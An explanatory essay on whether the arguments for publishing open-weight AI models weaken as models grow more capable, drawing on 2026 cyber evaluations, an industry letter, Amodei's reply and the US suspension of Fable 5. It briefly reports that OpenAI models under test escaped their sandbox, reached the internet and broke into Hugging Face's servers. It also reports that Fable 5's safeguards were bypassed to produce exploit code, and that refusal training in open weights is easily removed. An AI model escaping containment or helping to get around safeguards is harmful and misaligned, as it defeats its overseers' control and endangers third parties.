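# How the case for open-weight AI models changes as the models grow more capable

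## Open weights, capability and two ways an argument can weaken

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have all published such models. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers its developer controls, and users reach it only through the developer's interface. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about whether developers should keep publishing weights as models improve.

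Supporters of publication give many reasons, including privacy, cheaper research, more competition, better security and the claim that a ban would not work anyway. Some of these reasons depend on how capable the models are, and others do not. An argument is capability-independent if its premises are equally true of weak and strong models. For example, a hospital that runs a model on its own computers keeps its patients' records in the building however capable the model is. An argument is capability-sensitive if at least one of its premises becomes more or less true as models grow more capable. One example is the claim that society will have time to prepare for whatever a model can do, which depends heavily on what the model can do.

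### What publishing the weights permits

A model's weights are numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output, and the finished set holds what the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the launch post, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence*. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international team of researchers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Someone who downloads the finished weights pays only for the computers that run them.

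Bengio and colleagues describe access as a scale with seven steps. At the first, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next three allow use through an app, use through a programming interface, and fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) on the developer's servers. At the fifth step, the weights become public. The last two add the training code and data, first with licence restrictions and then without. Much of what the press calls "open source" AI stops at the fifth step, because the developer keeps the data and training code private. Intermediate options include staged release, where a few users get access first and the weights follow later if testing allows, and structured access, where vetted users get a deeper look at a model whose weights never become public.

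A user who has a model's weights can run it on private machines, adapt it to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and study its internals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, adds in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that an open model is dependable to build on because no provider can change or retire it, and that some safety research needs the weights.

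People who have a model's weights can also get around many of its safeguards. A closed developer can monitor requests, screen them with classifiers, ban users and withdraw the model, but these measures depend on controlling access and don't work on a private copy. The safeguard that remains is mostly refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and AISI notes that a user with the weights can often reverse it easily. Researchers are working on sturdier methods. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful material from the training data resists malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

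Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users but doesn't remove copies people have already saved or shared. A closed developer can fix a flaw for everyone at once, while an open developer can only publish a corrected version, and users who prefer the flawed one will keep it. A developer deciding whether to publish therefore has to forecast what people will do with the model for as long as copies exist, including with tools that may not exist yet.

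### Four meanings of "more capable"

People who argue about open weights often say that a model is or is not too capable to release. They can mean at least four things by this.

A model's capability can mean four things. The first is absolute capability, which is the set of tasks the model can carry out, whatever other models can do. The second is capability relative to the frontier, the most capable models in existence at the time. This is usually measured by the open–closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. The third is capability relative to society's defences, or whether the model can do things that existing protections would not stop. The fourth is worst-case capability, which is what a skilled and well-funded user could get out of the weights after modifying them.

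Kimi K3 shows how widely the answers can differ. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking skills in July 2026, shortly before its weights were due out, and published the results as the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In the other, ExploitBench, the model has to turn each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack.

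In absolute terms, Kimi K3 did well. It reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the previous month's most cyber-capable open-weight model, averaged step 11.

Kimi K3 did badly against the frontier. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench they gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. But a description like "well behind the frontier" can quickly go out of date. In October Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used general index, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. That index does not measure hacking in particular, so the result does not show that the gap in cyber skills had closed. Moonshot promised to release the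 new model's weights on 4 November.

On society's defences, AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. They tested it on a simulated network with no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path through it that the builders had included on purpose. A small firm with neglected computers should probably take the finding seriously, but a bank with a security team can infer much less from it.

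Worst-case capability is the measure we know least about. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests, so removing them would have added little. But the agencies ran only some of their usual evaluations because of how the model was hosted, and the published results are for the model as Moonshot built it, not for a version that an attacker had spent months improving. AISI says the set-up for its own tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro probably slightly underestimates the maximum capability of open models, since it made no special effort to get better performance from them. Step 17 is therefore best read as a lower bound. OpenAI came closer to measuring the maximum when it prepared its open gpt-oss models. It fine-tuned versions for harm and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability.

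Someone who calls Kimi K3 safe to publish because it trails the frontier may agree on every fact with someone who calls it unsafe because it can break into a small company. The distinction also matters because different arguments for openness depend on different meanings of capability. The argument from competition requires open models to be close to the frontier, while the argument that society will adapt requires them to lag behind it so that defenders have time to prepare. AISI measured that lag for cyber skills at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the wider interval between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its general availability.

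### How a premise fails and how a harm outgrows a benefit

An argument for open weights can weaken in two ways, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

An argument can weaken, first, because one of its premises becomes false. Suppose someone defends publishing a new model's weights by arguing that the model helps people who protect computer networks more than people who attack them. This may be true of one generation of models and false of the next, because the offence–defence balance (whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more) can shift. If it shifts towards attack, the argument no longer holds, and the balance becomes a reason against publication.

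In the second way, every premise of the argument stays true, but a growing harm outweighs the benefit. Privacy is the clearest example. The hospital's records are as safe with a very powerful open model as with a weak one, and someone can accept this and still oppose releasing a model that would also help people make weapons. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) makes this kind of argument. It accepts that open release has brought large net benefits for most software and AI, but argues that for some highly capable models in the near future, the risks might be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits.

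The invented figures below, in arbitrary units, illustrate the difference. The fixed benefit could be privacy. The benefit that levels off could be cheap access for businesses, which gain a good deal from a better model but have a limited number of tasks that need the very best one. Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size.

| Invented figures | Low capability | Middle capability | Top capability |
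|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benefit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Benefit that levels off | 10 | 15 | 17 |
| Expected harm | 1 | 8 | 40 |
| Net value of release | 19 | 17 | −13 |

Neither benefit shrinks as capability grows. A supporter of openness who cites them is right in all three columns, but release is still a mistake in the last one. The step from low to middle capability is a poor guide to the step after it. In the first step, expected harm grows eightfold but net value falls by only 2, so someone looking back from the middle column could reasonably report that the worries had not come true, even though net value falls by another 30 in the next step.

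If the second row stood for help to network defenders, and at top capability that help went to attackers instead, the 17 would drop to zero at best, and the net value to −30. This is the first kind of weakening, and its practical consequences differ from those of the second. When a harm merely outweighs a benefit, the benefit is still worth having, so it makes sense to look for another way of getting it, such as structured access, and to reconsider release if better defences reduce the harm. There is no such reason to do either when the benefit's premise has failed. Seger and colleagues, whose argument is of the outweighing kind, said that such models should not be open, "at least not initially", and looked for other ways to share them.

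The bottom row also depends on which other models are already open. If a model of equal strength is already open, a second release may add only 4 units of harm at the top level instead of 40, and the net value there becomes 10 + 17 − 4 = +23. The harm counted here is the marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. But +23 overstates the value of the release because it counts only the added harm but all of the benefit. If people can already download an equal model, they already have most of the privacy and cheap access too. If the benefits also shrank to a tenth, the net value would be negative again, at 2.7 − 4 = −1.3. A supporter who relies on marginal risk has to show that the new model duplicates existing harms more than existing benefits.

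### The industry letter of July 2026

In practice, people often combine several arguments for openness, as a letter from the summer of 2026 did. Kimi K3 had just come close to the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of their cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models. The options included sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign at first, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and the letter later had more than 200 signatories.

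The signatories make five main arguments, the first of which is about access. A start-up, university or public agency can build on a published model instead of paying to train its own or buying the most expensive service for routine work. This benefit probably grows with capability and then levels off. The letter itself suggests this when it recommends keeping frontier-scale models for "genuine frontier problems" and using smaller, specialised ones everywhere else. If most everyday work does not need the strongest model, then most of the benefit of access does not depend on publishing that model.

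Another argument for open weights is that they increase competition among model developers and among sellers of cloud computing, chips and applications, which lowers prices and spreads the gains. The strength of this argument depends on how far open models trail the frontier. An open model that is years behind puts little pressure on the price of the best closed models, though it may compete well for simpler work.

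The customer-control argument is that organisations can keep control of their own data, adapt a model to their needs, run it where they like and avoid depending on one supplier. Almost none of this depends on how capable the model is, so the argument provisionally belongs with the capability-independent ones. Greater capability does not make these arguments false, though a growing harm can outweigh them.

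On defence, the signatories reason that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength to find weaknesses and prepare for attacks. The conclusion that weights should be public follows only if defenders cannot get what they need from closed models and publication helps defenders more than attackers. Both conditions can change as models improve, so this argument is more sensitive to capability than the other four.

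The last argument is scrutiny. A broad community can examine an open model, find its flaws and develop safeguards, whereas a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders never detect, and reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. This argument weakens only in part as models grow more capable, because access to the weights allows inspection at any level of capability. But the signatories' comparison with open-source software also assumes that finding a flaw leads to fixing it. A fix to published weights reaches only those who choose to install it, and this matters more as the flaw becomes more dangerous.

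The signatories accept that openness carries dangers, since published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose prohibition and ask instead for protections against demonstrated harms. They do not name a level of capability at which any of the five arguments would stop working, so a reader could apply the whole letter unchanged to a model ten times as strong. Extending at least two of the arguments that far without revision seems hasty.

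### Amodei's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on the company's website on 27 July. Anthropic had become the best-known company not to sign, and some critics had accused it of wanting open models banned. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei then separated two fears. The greater one is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has and uses it for military superiority or repression. This danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, and the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret. The lesser fear is that people misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend.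 For this second fear, he thinks open weights may carry a higher risk than closed models, because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply and nobody can recall the weights. But he argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would not help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones to worry about.

He asked for three measures instead of a ban: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thought the testing would have to be global to work, and that China might have its own reasons to cooperate on biological weapons.

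Amodei accepted the first three of the letter's five arguments. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He rejected the other two as general claims. He saw no reason to assume that open models make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and his main worry was biology.

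The split matches the distinction between the two kinds of weakening fairly closely. On Amodei's view, if the arguments from access, competition and customer control lose at some level of capability, it is because a danger has come to outweigh them. He does not say that these benefits become less real as models improve. With the arguments from defence and scrutiny, he disputes whether the premises are true. Neither document settles this with evidence. The letter contains no measurements, and the reply contains a concern about biology and a proposal for testing.

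That proposal is harder to carry out for open models. Testers can evaluate a closed model with the safeguards its users will face. For an open model they need to measure worst-case capability, so they would have to modify the weights as a determined attacker would, and Bengio and colleagues say that open models need this additional testing. The result would still depend on how hard the testers tried. Amodei allows that the answer could favour openness, and mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that may make open models safer.

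Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and cheaper models could shift more AI revenue to hardware, as The Straits Times observed in *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026). Lü Qian (2026) described the interests of Nvidia and other signatories in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models and related businesses. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, but its cloud business also benefits from open models because they keep it from depending on a single closed supplier. Meta can undercut rivals' subscriptions by giving models away. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz invest in start-ups that cannot afford to train large models themselves.

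Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells access to closed models. Its revenue had reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), and on 1 June it announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warned that Nvidia could push down Anthropic's prices by offering strong open models at low cost. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this was his aim.

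These interests are a good reason to check each side's premises, but they do not show which premises are false. They do not even reliably predict who signed the letter, since OpenAI and Google also sell closed frontier models and both signed it.

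## Reproducibility, privacy and protection against lock-in

The industry letter presented customer control as one benefit of open weights, but control includes at least two: keeping data private and not depending on a supplier. Scientists also argue for open weights on the grounds of reproducibility, the ability to repeat someone else's experiment and get the same result. All three arguments depend on having a copy of the weights, so they hold up well as models grow more capable, but they establish less than their supporters often want.

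### Repeating a result

The argument from reproducibility goes like this:

1. To check a result about a model, other researchers must be able to repeat the test on the same model.
2. A model reliably stays the same only if people other than its developer can keep a copy.
3. Research that relies on AI models therefore needs models with published weights.

Closed models have changed in ways that give researchers good reason to want their own copy. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same questions. The model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, which is close to chance. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over the same months, so researchers could not assume that models drift in one direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition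 Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a change in a newer model. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Providers also retire models altogether. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 8,931 mentions of named models in the abstracts of biomedical papers, 78% of them of commercial closed models. In about 42% of all mentions, the provider had withdrawn the model before the paper came out or was due to withdraw it within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had retired it. The count leaves out unannounced changes to models that stay in service, so it may understate the problem. But nobody knows how many of those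 papers other researchers would have tried to repeat.

Some research does not need a fixed model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, think a closed model is enough to show that some model can do a task, or to produce answers that people can check by other means. A mathematical proof, for example, can still be checked if the model that wrote it is changed or withdrawn. But a researcher who claims that one model outperforms another needs to know which version ran and what the provider added to it. Providers add hidden instructions, filters and search tools, and an outsider can't separate their effects from the model's. Anyone with the weights can run the model without these additions. Michaelov and colleagues consider closed models useless for studying a model's internal mechanisms.

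Even with open weights, researchers may be unable to repeat a result exactly. Different chips, software or compression can change a model's output, and a hosting site can remove the weights. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record their set-up and, if they can, store their own copy of the model.

### Keeping data in the building

The argument from privacy has a similar shape:

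1. Some organisations hold data that they must not show to an outside company.
2. A provider cannot keep, leak or hand over data that it never receives.
3. An organisation that has a model's weights can run the model on its own machines and send the provider nothing.
4. Such organisations therefore need open-weight models.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya, for example, uses both open and closed models, as it explained in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). It often finds closed models better for general analysis and drafting, but considers open ones important for classified or legally privileged material that cannot leave its systems. The privacy argument for open models applies only to exposure by a provider. Thieves can still break into the firm's own servers, and a small office with poor security might keep its data safer with a large cloud company.

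Customers can also get some privacy by contract. Many companies had "zero data retention" agreements with Anthropic, under which it did not store their requests. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then its strongest generally available model, and gave a small group of vetted partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. It required all traffic on both models to be stored for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that this rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and allowed no opt-out.

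Anthropic said it needed to retain data because it could identify sophisticated misuse only by looking across many requests. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted their use internally. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after the launch. In the meantime, customers who objected could keep using older Claude models on the old terms, so nobody had to hand over data. But the episode is good evidence that a contract protects privacy less securely than possessing the weights does.

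### The suspension of June 2026

Lock-in means depending on a supplier so heavily that leaving is very costly. The argument from lock-in is:

1. An organisation that builds its work on a model suffers if someone withdraws the model, raises its price or replaces it with a different version.
2. A provider can do any of these things to a model on its own servers.
3. Nobody can do them to a copy that the organisation runs itself.
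4. Organisations that depend on AI therefore need open-weight models.

For years the standard illustrations were price rises and retired models. Then, in June 2026, the US government made a much more dramatic one.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Its other models stayed available. A client note from the law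 firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic tested weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. This account comes from a company with a strong interest in the matter. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, which Commerce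 Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July.

An organisation running an open model on its own machines would have kept its access to the model throughout those 19 days. A new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, also came out within days of the order. In *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the institute's director, computer scientist James Landay, called the episode a preview of how quickly access to closed models can become a bargaining chip.

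Holding a copy of the weights protects a user well against the provider, and less well against the user's own government. A government cannot delete the weights from a bank's servers, but it can forbid the bank to use them. In late July the White House floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a survey by the analyst firm RedMonk. A bank that complied with such a ban would lose Kimi K3 as completely as it had lost Fable 5.

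Having a model's weights also doesn't entitle users to the next version. Meta followed its open Llama models with Muse Spark, which was closed at launch, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a more restrictive licence than its predecessor. Users kept the older models but could not count on improvements.

### A model from 2019 and a model far beyond today's

OpenAI's GPT-2 is a useful test case for weak models. OpenAI withheld the strongest version at first, partly for fear of spam, and published its weights later in 2019. The model can do very little by current standards, but anyone who saved a copy can still repeat every experiment on it. Text typed into the model stays on the laptop that runs it, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the saved copies.

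OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 but not those of GPT-3, its far stronger successor, which it retired in January 2024. Wolfrath and colleagues found 63 biomedical papers that used GPT-3, 32 of them published after the retirement date. Researchers can still repeat experiments on GPT-2 but not on GPT-3, because they can run GPT-2 themselves.

The premises of these three arguments are as true of a far more capable model as of GPT-2. Suppose a future model outperforms every human expert in every field, and a hospital keeps the model's weights on a computer in a locked room. The file does not change from year to year, so researchers can repeat their tests. The developer receives no patient records and cannot switch the model off.

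Keeping the weights in the building protects data less reliably as models grow more capable. It was enough with GPT-2, which had no way of sending data anywhere. A strong model working as an agent, with tools and a network connection, could send a hospital's records out by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills found a flaw in the software meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, as Mishcon de Reya recounts. Those models were closed, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their refusals, but an open model with similar skills could presumably do the same. A hospital running a very strong model would therefore also have to make sure that the computer had no way to send data out.

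### What it takes to run Kimi K3

All three arguments depend on users being able to run the models they download. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and fits on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, nearly 1,900 times as many. It uses only 104 billion of them for each token, or word fragment, according to *Kimi K3*, its download page on Hugging Face. This saves computation but little memory, because the next token may use different parameters.

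The model is a 1.56-terabyte download even though most of its weights take up only four bits each, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model on widely used open-source software, gives a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 chips, and more than one server for production traffic. According to a post on Hugging Face, eight chips with 288 gigabytes each provide about 2.3 terabytes, enough for the weights and the model's working memory. Chips of the previous generation hold less, so a user needs at least 16 of them.

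A server with eight B300 chips, which have the same amount of memory, rents from $40,228 a month, according to DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)*. Hourly prices that Thunder Compute collected in October 2026 ranged from $7.10 to $17.80 per chip, or $57 to $142 for all eight. Cyfuture Cloud's *Expected NVIDIA B300 GPU Price and Server Cost in 2026* gives a rough estimate that the server might cost $400,000 to $500,000 to buy, which is about a year's rent at DataPacket's price. Eight chips is the low end, and Moonshot recommended 64 or more, as Northflank (2026) reported before the weights came out. At the cheapest hourly rate, renting 64 B300s would cost about $330,000 a month.

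Hardly anyone would pay this to save money. Moonshot's own service charges $15 per million tokens of output. The monthly rent on the smallest set-up would buy about 2.7 billion output tokens at that price, ignoring the charge for input, or roughly 1,000 per second running continuously. A hospital that generates far fewer tokens would be paying mainly for privacy and control. A large bank or a ministry may well think those worth half a million dollars a year, but a village clinic couldn't afford it.

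The clinic could run the model on rented servers and keep part of each benefit. The version stays fixed if the clinic supplies the file. The clinic's data goes to the hosting company instead of Moonshot, which may or may not be an improvement. If the host raises its prices, the clinic can switch to another that offers the same model, but its choice of hosts still depends on Moonshot because of the licence terms. A company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can resell Kimi K3 as a cloud service, according to the newsletter Interconnected, and almost every cloud platform that resells models is over that limit.

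Smaller models avoid most of this. IBM's Granite models have 30 billion parameters or fewer, and many customers run them on their own premises. Stored at four bits each, 30 billion parameters take up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. A small model published next year may well match a large one from this year. At any given time, though, the strongest open models are likely to be among those the fewest people can run. The premises of the three arguments remain true as models grow more capable, but fewer people can act on them.

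### Repeating the training

Researchers can use Kimi K3's weights to put the same question to the model a thousand times, but they cannot repeat its training because Moonshot did not publish the training data and at least some of the other things they would need. Landay calls publishing only the weights "open distribution" to distinguish it from an open model.

The difference matters whenever researchers want to know why a model behaves as it does. Suppose a medical model gives worse advice about one group of patients. With the weights, a researcher can measure the fault and look for signs of it inside the network. To find out whether a particular set of documents caused it, the researcher would want to see the training data and, ideally, train a second model without those documents. Landay similarly argues that nobody can trace a model's cultural assumptions to its training data without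 access to that data.

Some developers publish everything. The research institute AI2 releases its OLMo models with their training data, code and copies saved at intermediate stages of training, according to *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026). These models are much more useful for this kind of science than Kimi K3, although they are far less capable. Even complete openness would help less at the frontier, because very few laboratories could afford to repeat a training run to check a result. Weights are enough to repeat a test at any level of capability, but repeating the training also requires data, code and computing power, and the cost of these rises with the size of the model.

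### How good the open model has to be

None of the premises requires a frontier model. A hospital that wants to summarise patient notes privately needs a model that summarises them well, whether or not another model can prove theorems. Wolfrath and colleagues cite studies in which open models were competitive with closed ones at summarising medical evidence and extracting findings from radiology reports.

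Researchers who campaign for reproducibility tend to make similarly modest requests. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that studies of closed models include at least one open model as a baseline. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) also favours an open baseline, but concedes that open models often lag behind the best closed ones. Because a baseline is meant to stay fixed, an old model can serve as well as a new one.

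So the arguments support having some adequate open model, which may be well behind the frontier, but they do not show that the most capable model must be open. A government could forbid publication of only the strongest models, and the hospital would still have everything it needs and would keep it, because release is permanent. Supporters of openness usually cite this permanence to show that restriction is pointless. Here it weakens their case, because every adequate model already published makes these particular arguments less of a reason to publish a stronger one.

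Research about a particular closed model is an exception. If a paper reports that GPT-5 gives dangerous medical advice, nobody can check the finding by testing Llama. Such cases may be common, since OpenAI's models accounted for 66% of the mentions that Wolfrath and colleagues counted, and some safety research has the same problem. Here the argument from reproducibility does apply to frontier models. But researchers need lasting access to the model they are studying, and publishing its weights is only one way to provide that.

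### Whether dependence grows with capability

A supporter of open weights could reply that the standard for an adequate model rises as models improve. Organisations give more of their work to AI, and their staff lose practice at doing it themselves. Whether a model is good enough for a law firm may depend on what the opposing firm is using. Landay adds that a closed provider accumulates more of a customer's data and history the longer the customer stays, which makes leaving more expensive. If all this is right, lock-in gets worse as capability rises, and an open model from two years ago does not protect against it.

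Events in 2026 support the reply in one respect. The export order and the retention rule both applied to Anthropic's strongest models but not its older ones, in both cases because of what the models could do. As closed models become more capable, providers have more reason to monitor users and governments have more reason to cut off their access, so users of weak models face much less risk of either.

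But an organisation that cannot work without AI needs a fallback, which can be somewhat worse than the original model. In June, Anthropic's customers could return to Claude Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every system that called the suspended models and consider disabling it or rerouting it, which requires a second model. On capability in general, RedMonk puts Kimi K3 roughly level with Opus 4.8 and regards the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 as unimportant for many tasks.

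The June suspension is weak evidence about what happens when customers lose a model they depend on heavily. They had been using Fable 5 for only three days, so most of them could switch back to an older model and work as they had the week before. A cut-off after three years of use would be a much better test, but no one has seen one.

Some work needs a fallback close to the frontier. This might include defending networks against attackers with frontier models, or competing in a close research race. For organisations doing such work, only an open model near the frontier gives full protection against lock-in. But publishing a model that capable is also likely to do the most harm, so the benefit must be larger to justify it. Open models still should not fall too far behind. Most organisations could probably manage with a gap of some months, which is about what AISI measured for cyber skills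 in 2026, but a gap of several years would leave many of them without a usable alternative.

### Substitutes for publishing the weights

All three arguments depend on the assumption that users can get the benefit only by having the weights, so closed developers can weaken them by providing the same benefit without releasing the weights.

| Substitute | Repeating results | Keeping data private | Avoiding lock-in |
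|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Allows study of a model's internals while access lasts | No help | No help |
| Guaranteed access to old versions | Meets most of the need if outsiders can verify the version | No help | Prevents forced upgrades, but not a cut-off |
| Secure hosted computing | No help by itself | Meets most of the need | No help |
| A weaker open model | Gives a stable baseline, but cannot check claims about a closed model | Meets the need in full | Meets the need for any task the model can do |

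Guaranteed access to old versions would help science most. Michaelov and colleagues say that users would need to be able to choose an exact version, the provider would need to commit to keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and there would need to be some assurance that it was keeping that commitment. They knew of no provider that offered all this. It would probably cost little compared with training new models, so its absence may have more to do with low demand than with difficulty. Researchers would still need to know which filters and hidden instructions ran with the model, or be able to switch them off.

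Structured access would help scientists, but it failed its only public test as protection against lock-in. Anthropic had vetted the partners it gave Mythos 5 for defensive security work, but they lost access on 12 June along with everyone else. Some American organisations got it back after two weeks. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its other partners, including those abroad.

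For privacy, Anthropic offers a substitute of its own. After customers objected to its retention rule, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data needed for monitoring in cloud storage that the customer controls. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that Anthropic describes the result as equal to zero retention. This should satisfy many companies that objected to someone else storing their data. It doesn't help organisations whose data must stay on site, because the model still runs elsewhere. Customers also have to trust that the terms, which changed twice in the summer of 2026, won't change again.

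No closed substitute fully protects against lock-in. A provider can promise fixed prices and long notice of changes, and a customer can sign up with two providers, but whoever runs the servers can still switch the model off or be ordered to. Someone who cares most about that risk has a strong reason to keep a copy of an open model, at whatever level of capability the work requires.

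## Whether research and economic benefits grow with capability

Supporters of openness tend to treat research and economic growth as benefits that rise with capability, because scientists and businesses get more done with a better model. Privacy, by contrast, is worth about the same to a hospital whatever model it runs. Much of the rise in research and economic benefits comes from the better model itself, which people can also use without having its weights. The argument therefore depends on how much publishing the weights adds, and on whether that added benefit grows with capability.

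### Measuring the benefit against interface access

The benefit of openness is the value people get from an open model minus the value they would get if its developer offered the same model only through an interface. For a model of capability *c*:

*benefit(c) = value with open weights(c) − value through an interface(c)*

A more capable model is normally worth more both through an interface and as a copy that users run themselves, but the added benefit of having the copy may not grow. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm saves $10 million a year by using a model through an interface and $11 million by running its own modified copy, so openness is worth $1 million a year to the firm. If a much better model raises those savings to $20 million and $21 million, the open model is almost twice as valuable, but openness is still worth $1 million a year.

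In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) asks how much larger GDP would be if a model's weights were public than if its developer sold access to the model but kept the weights private. He doubts that the difference would reach even 0.1% to 1%.

The comparison is harder when customers would refuse the interface version. Nathan Lambert, who was building open models at the research institute AI2, told Turing Post in early 2026 that Chinese companies know wealthy American customers won't send their data to China. The companies can reach those customers only by publishing weights. The interface version is worth almost nothing to these customers, so the value they get from openness is nearly the full value of the model, minus the value of the next-best model they would be willing to use.

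### Flat, levelling-off and growing benefits

The benefit of openness could stay the same as models grow more capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. A model available only online couldn't do this, so openness matters a great deal to these farmers, but a stronger model that doesn't fit on the phone wouldn't help them.

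The benefit could also rise and then level off. If a law firm trains an open model on its own contracts, starting with a better model helps until the model's drafts need hardly any correction, and after that the firm gains little from further improvement.

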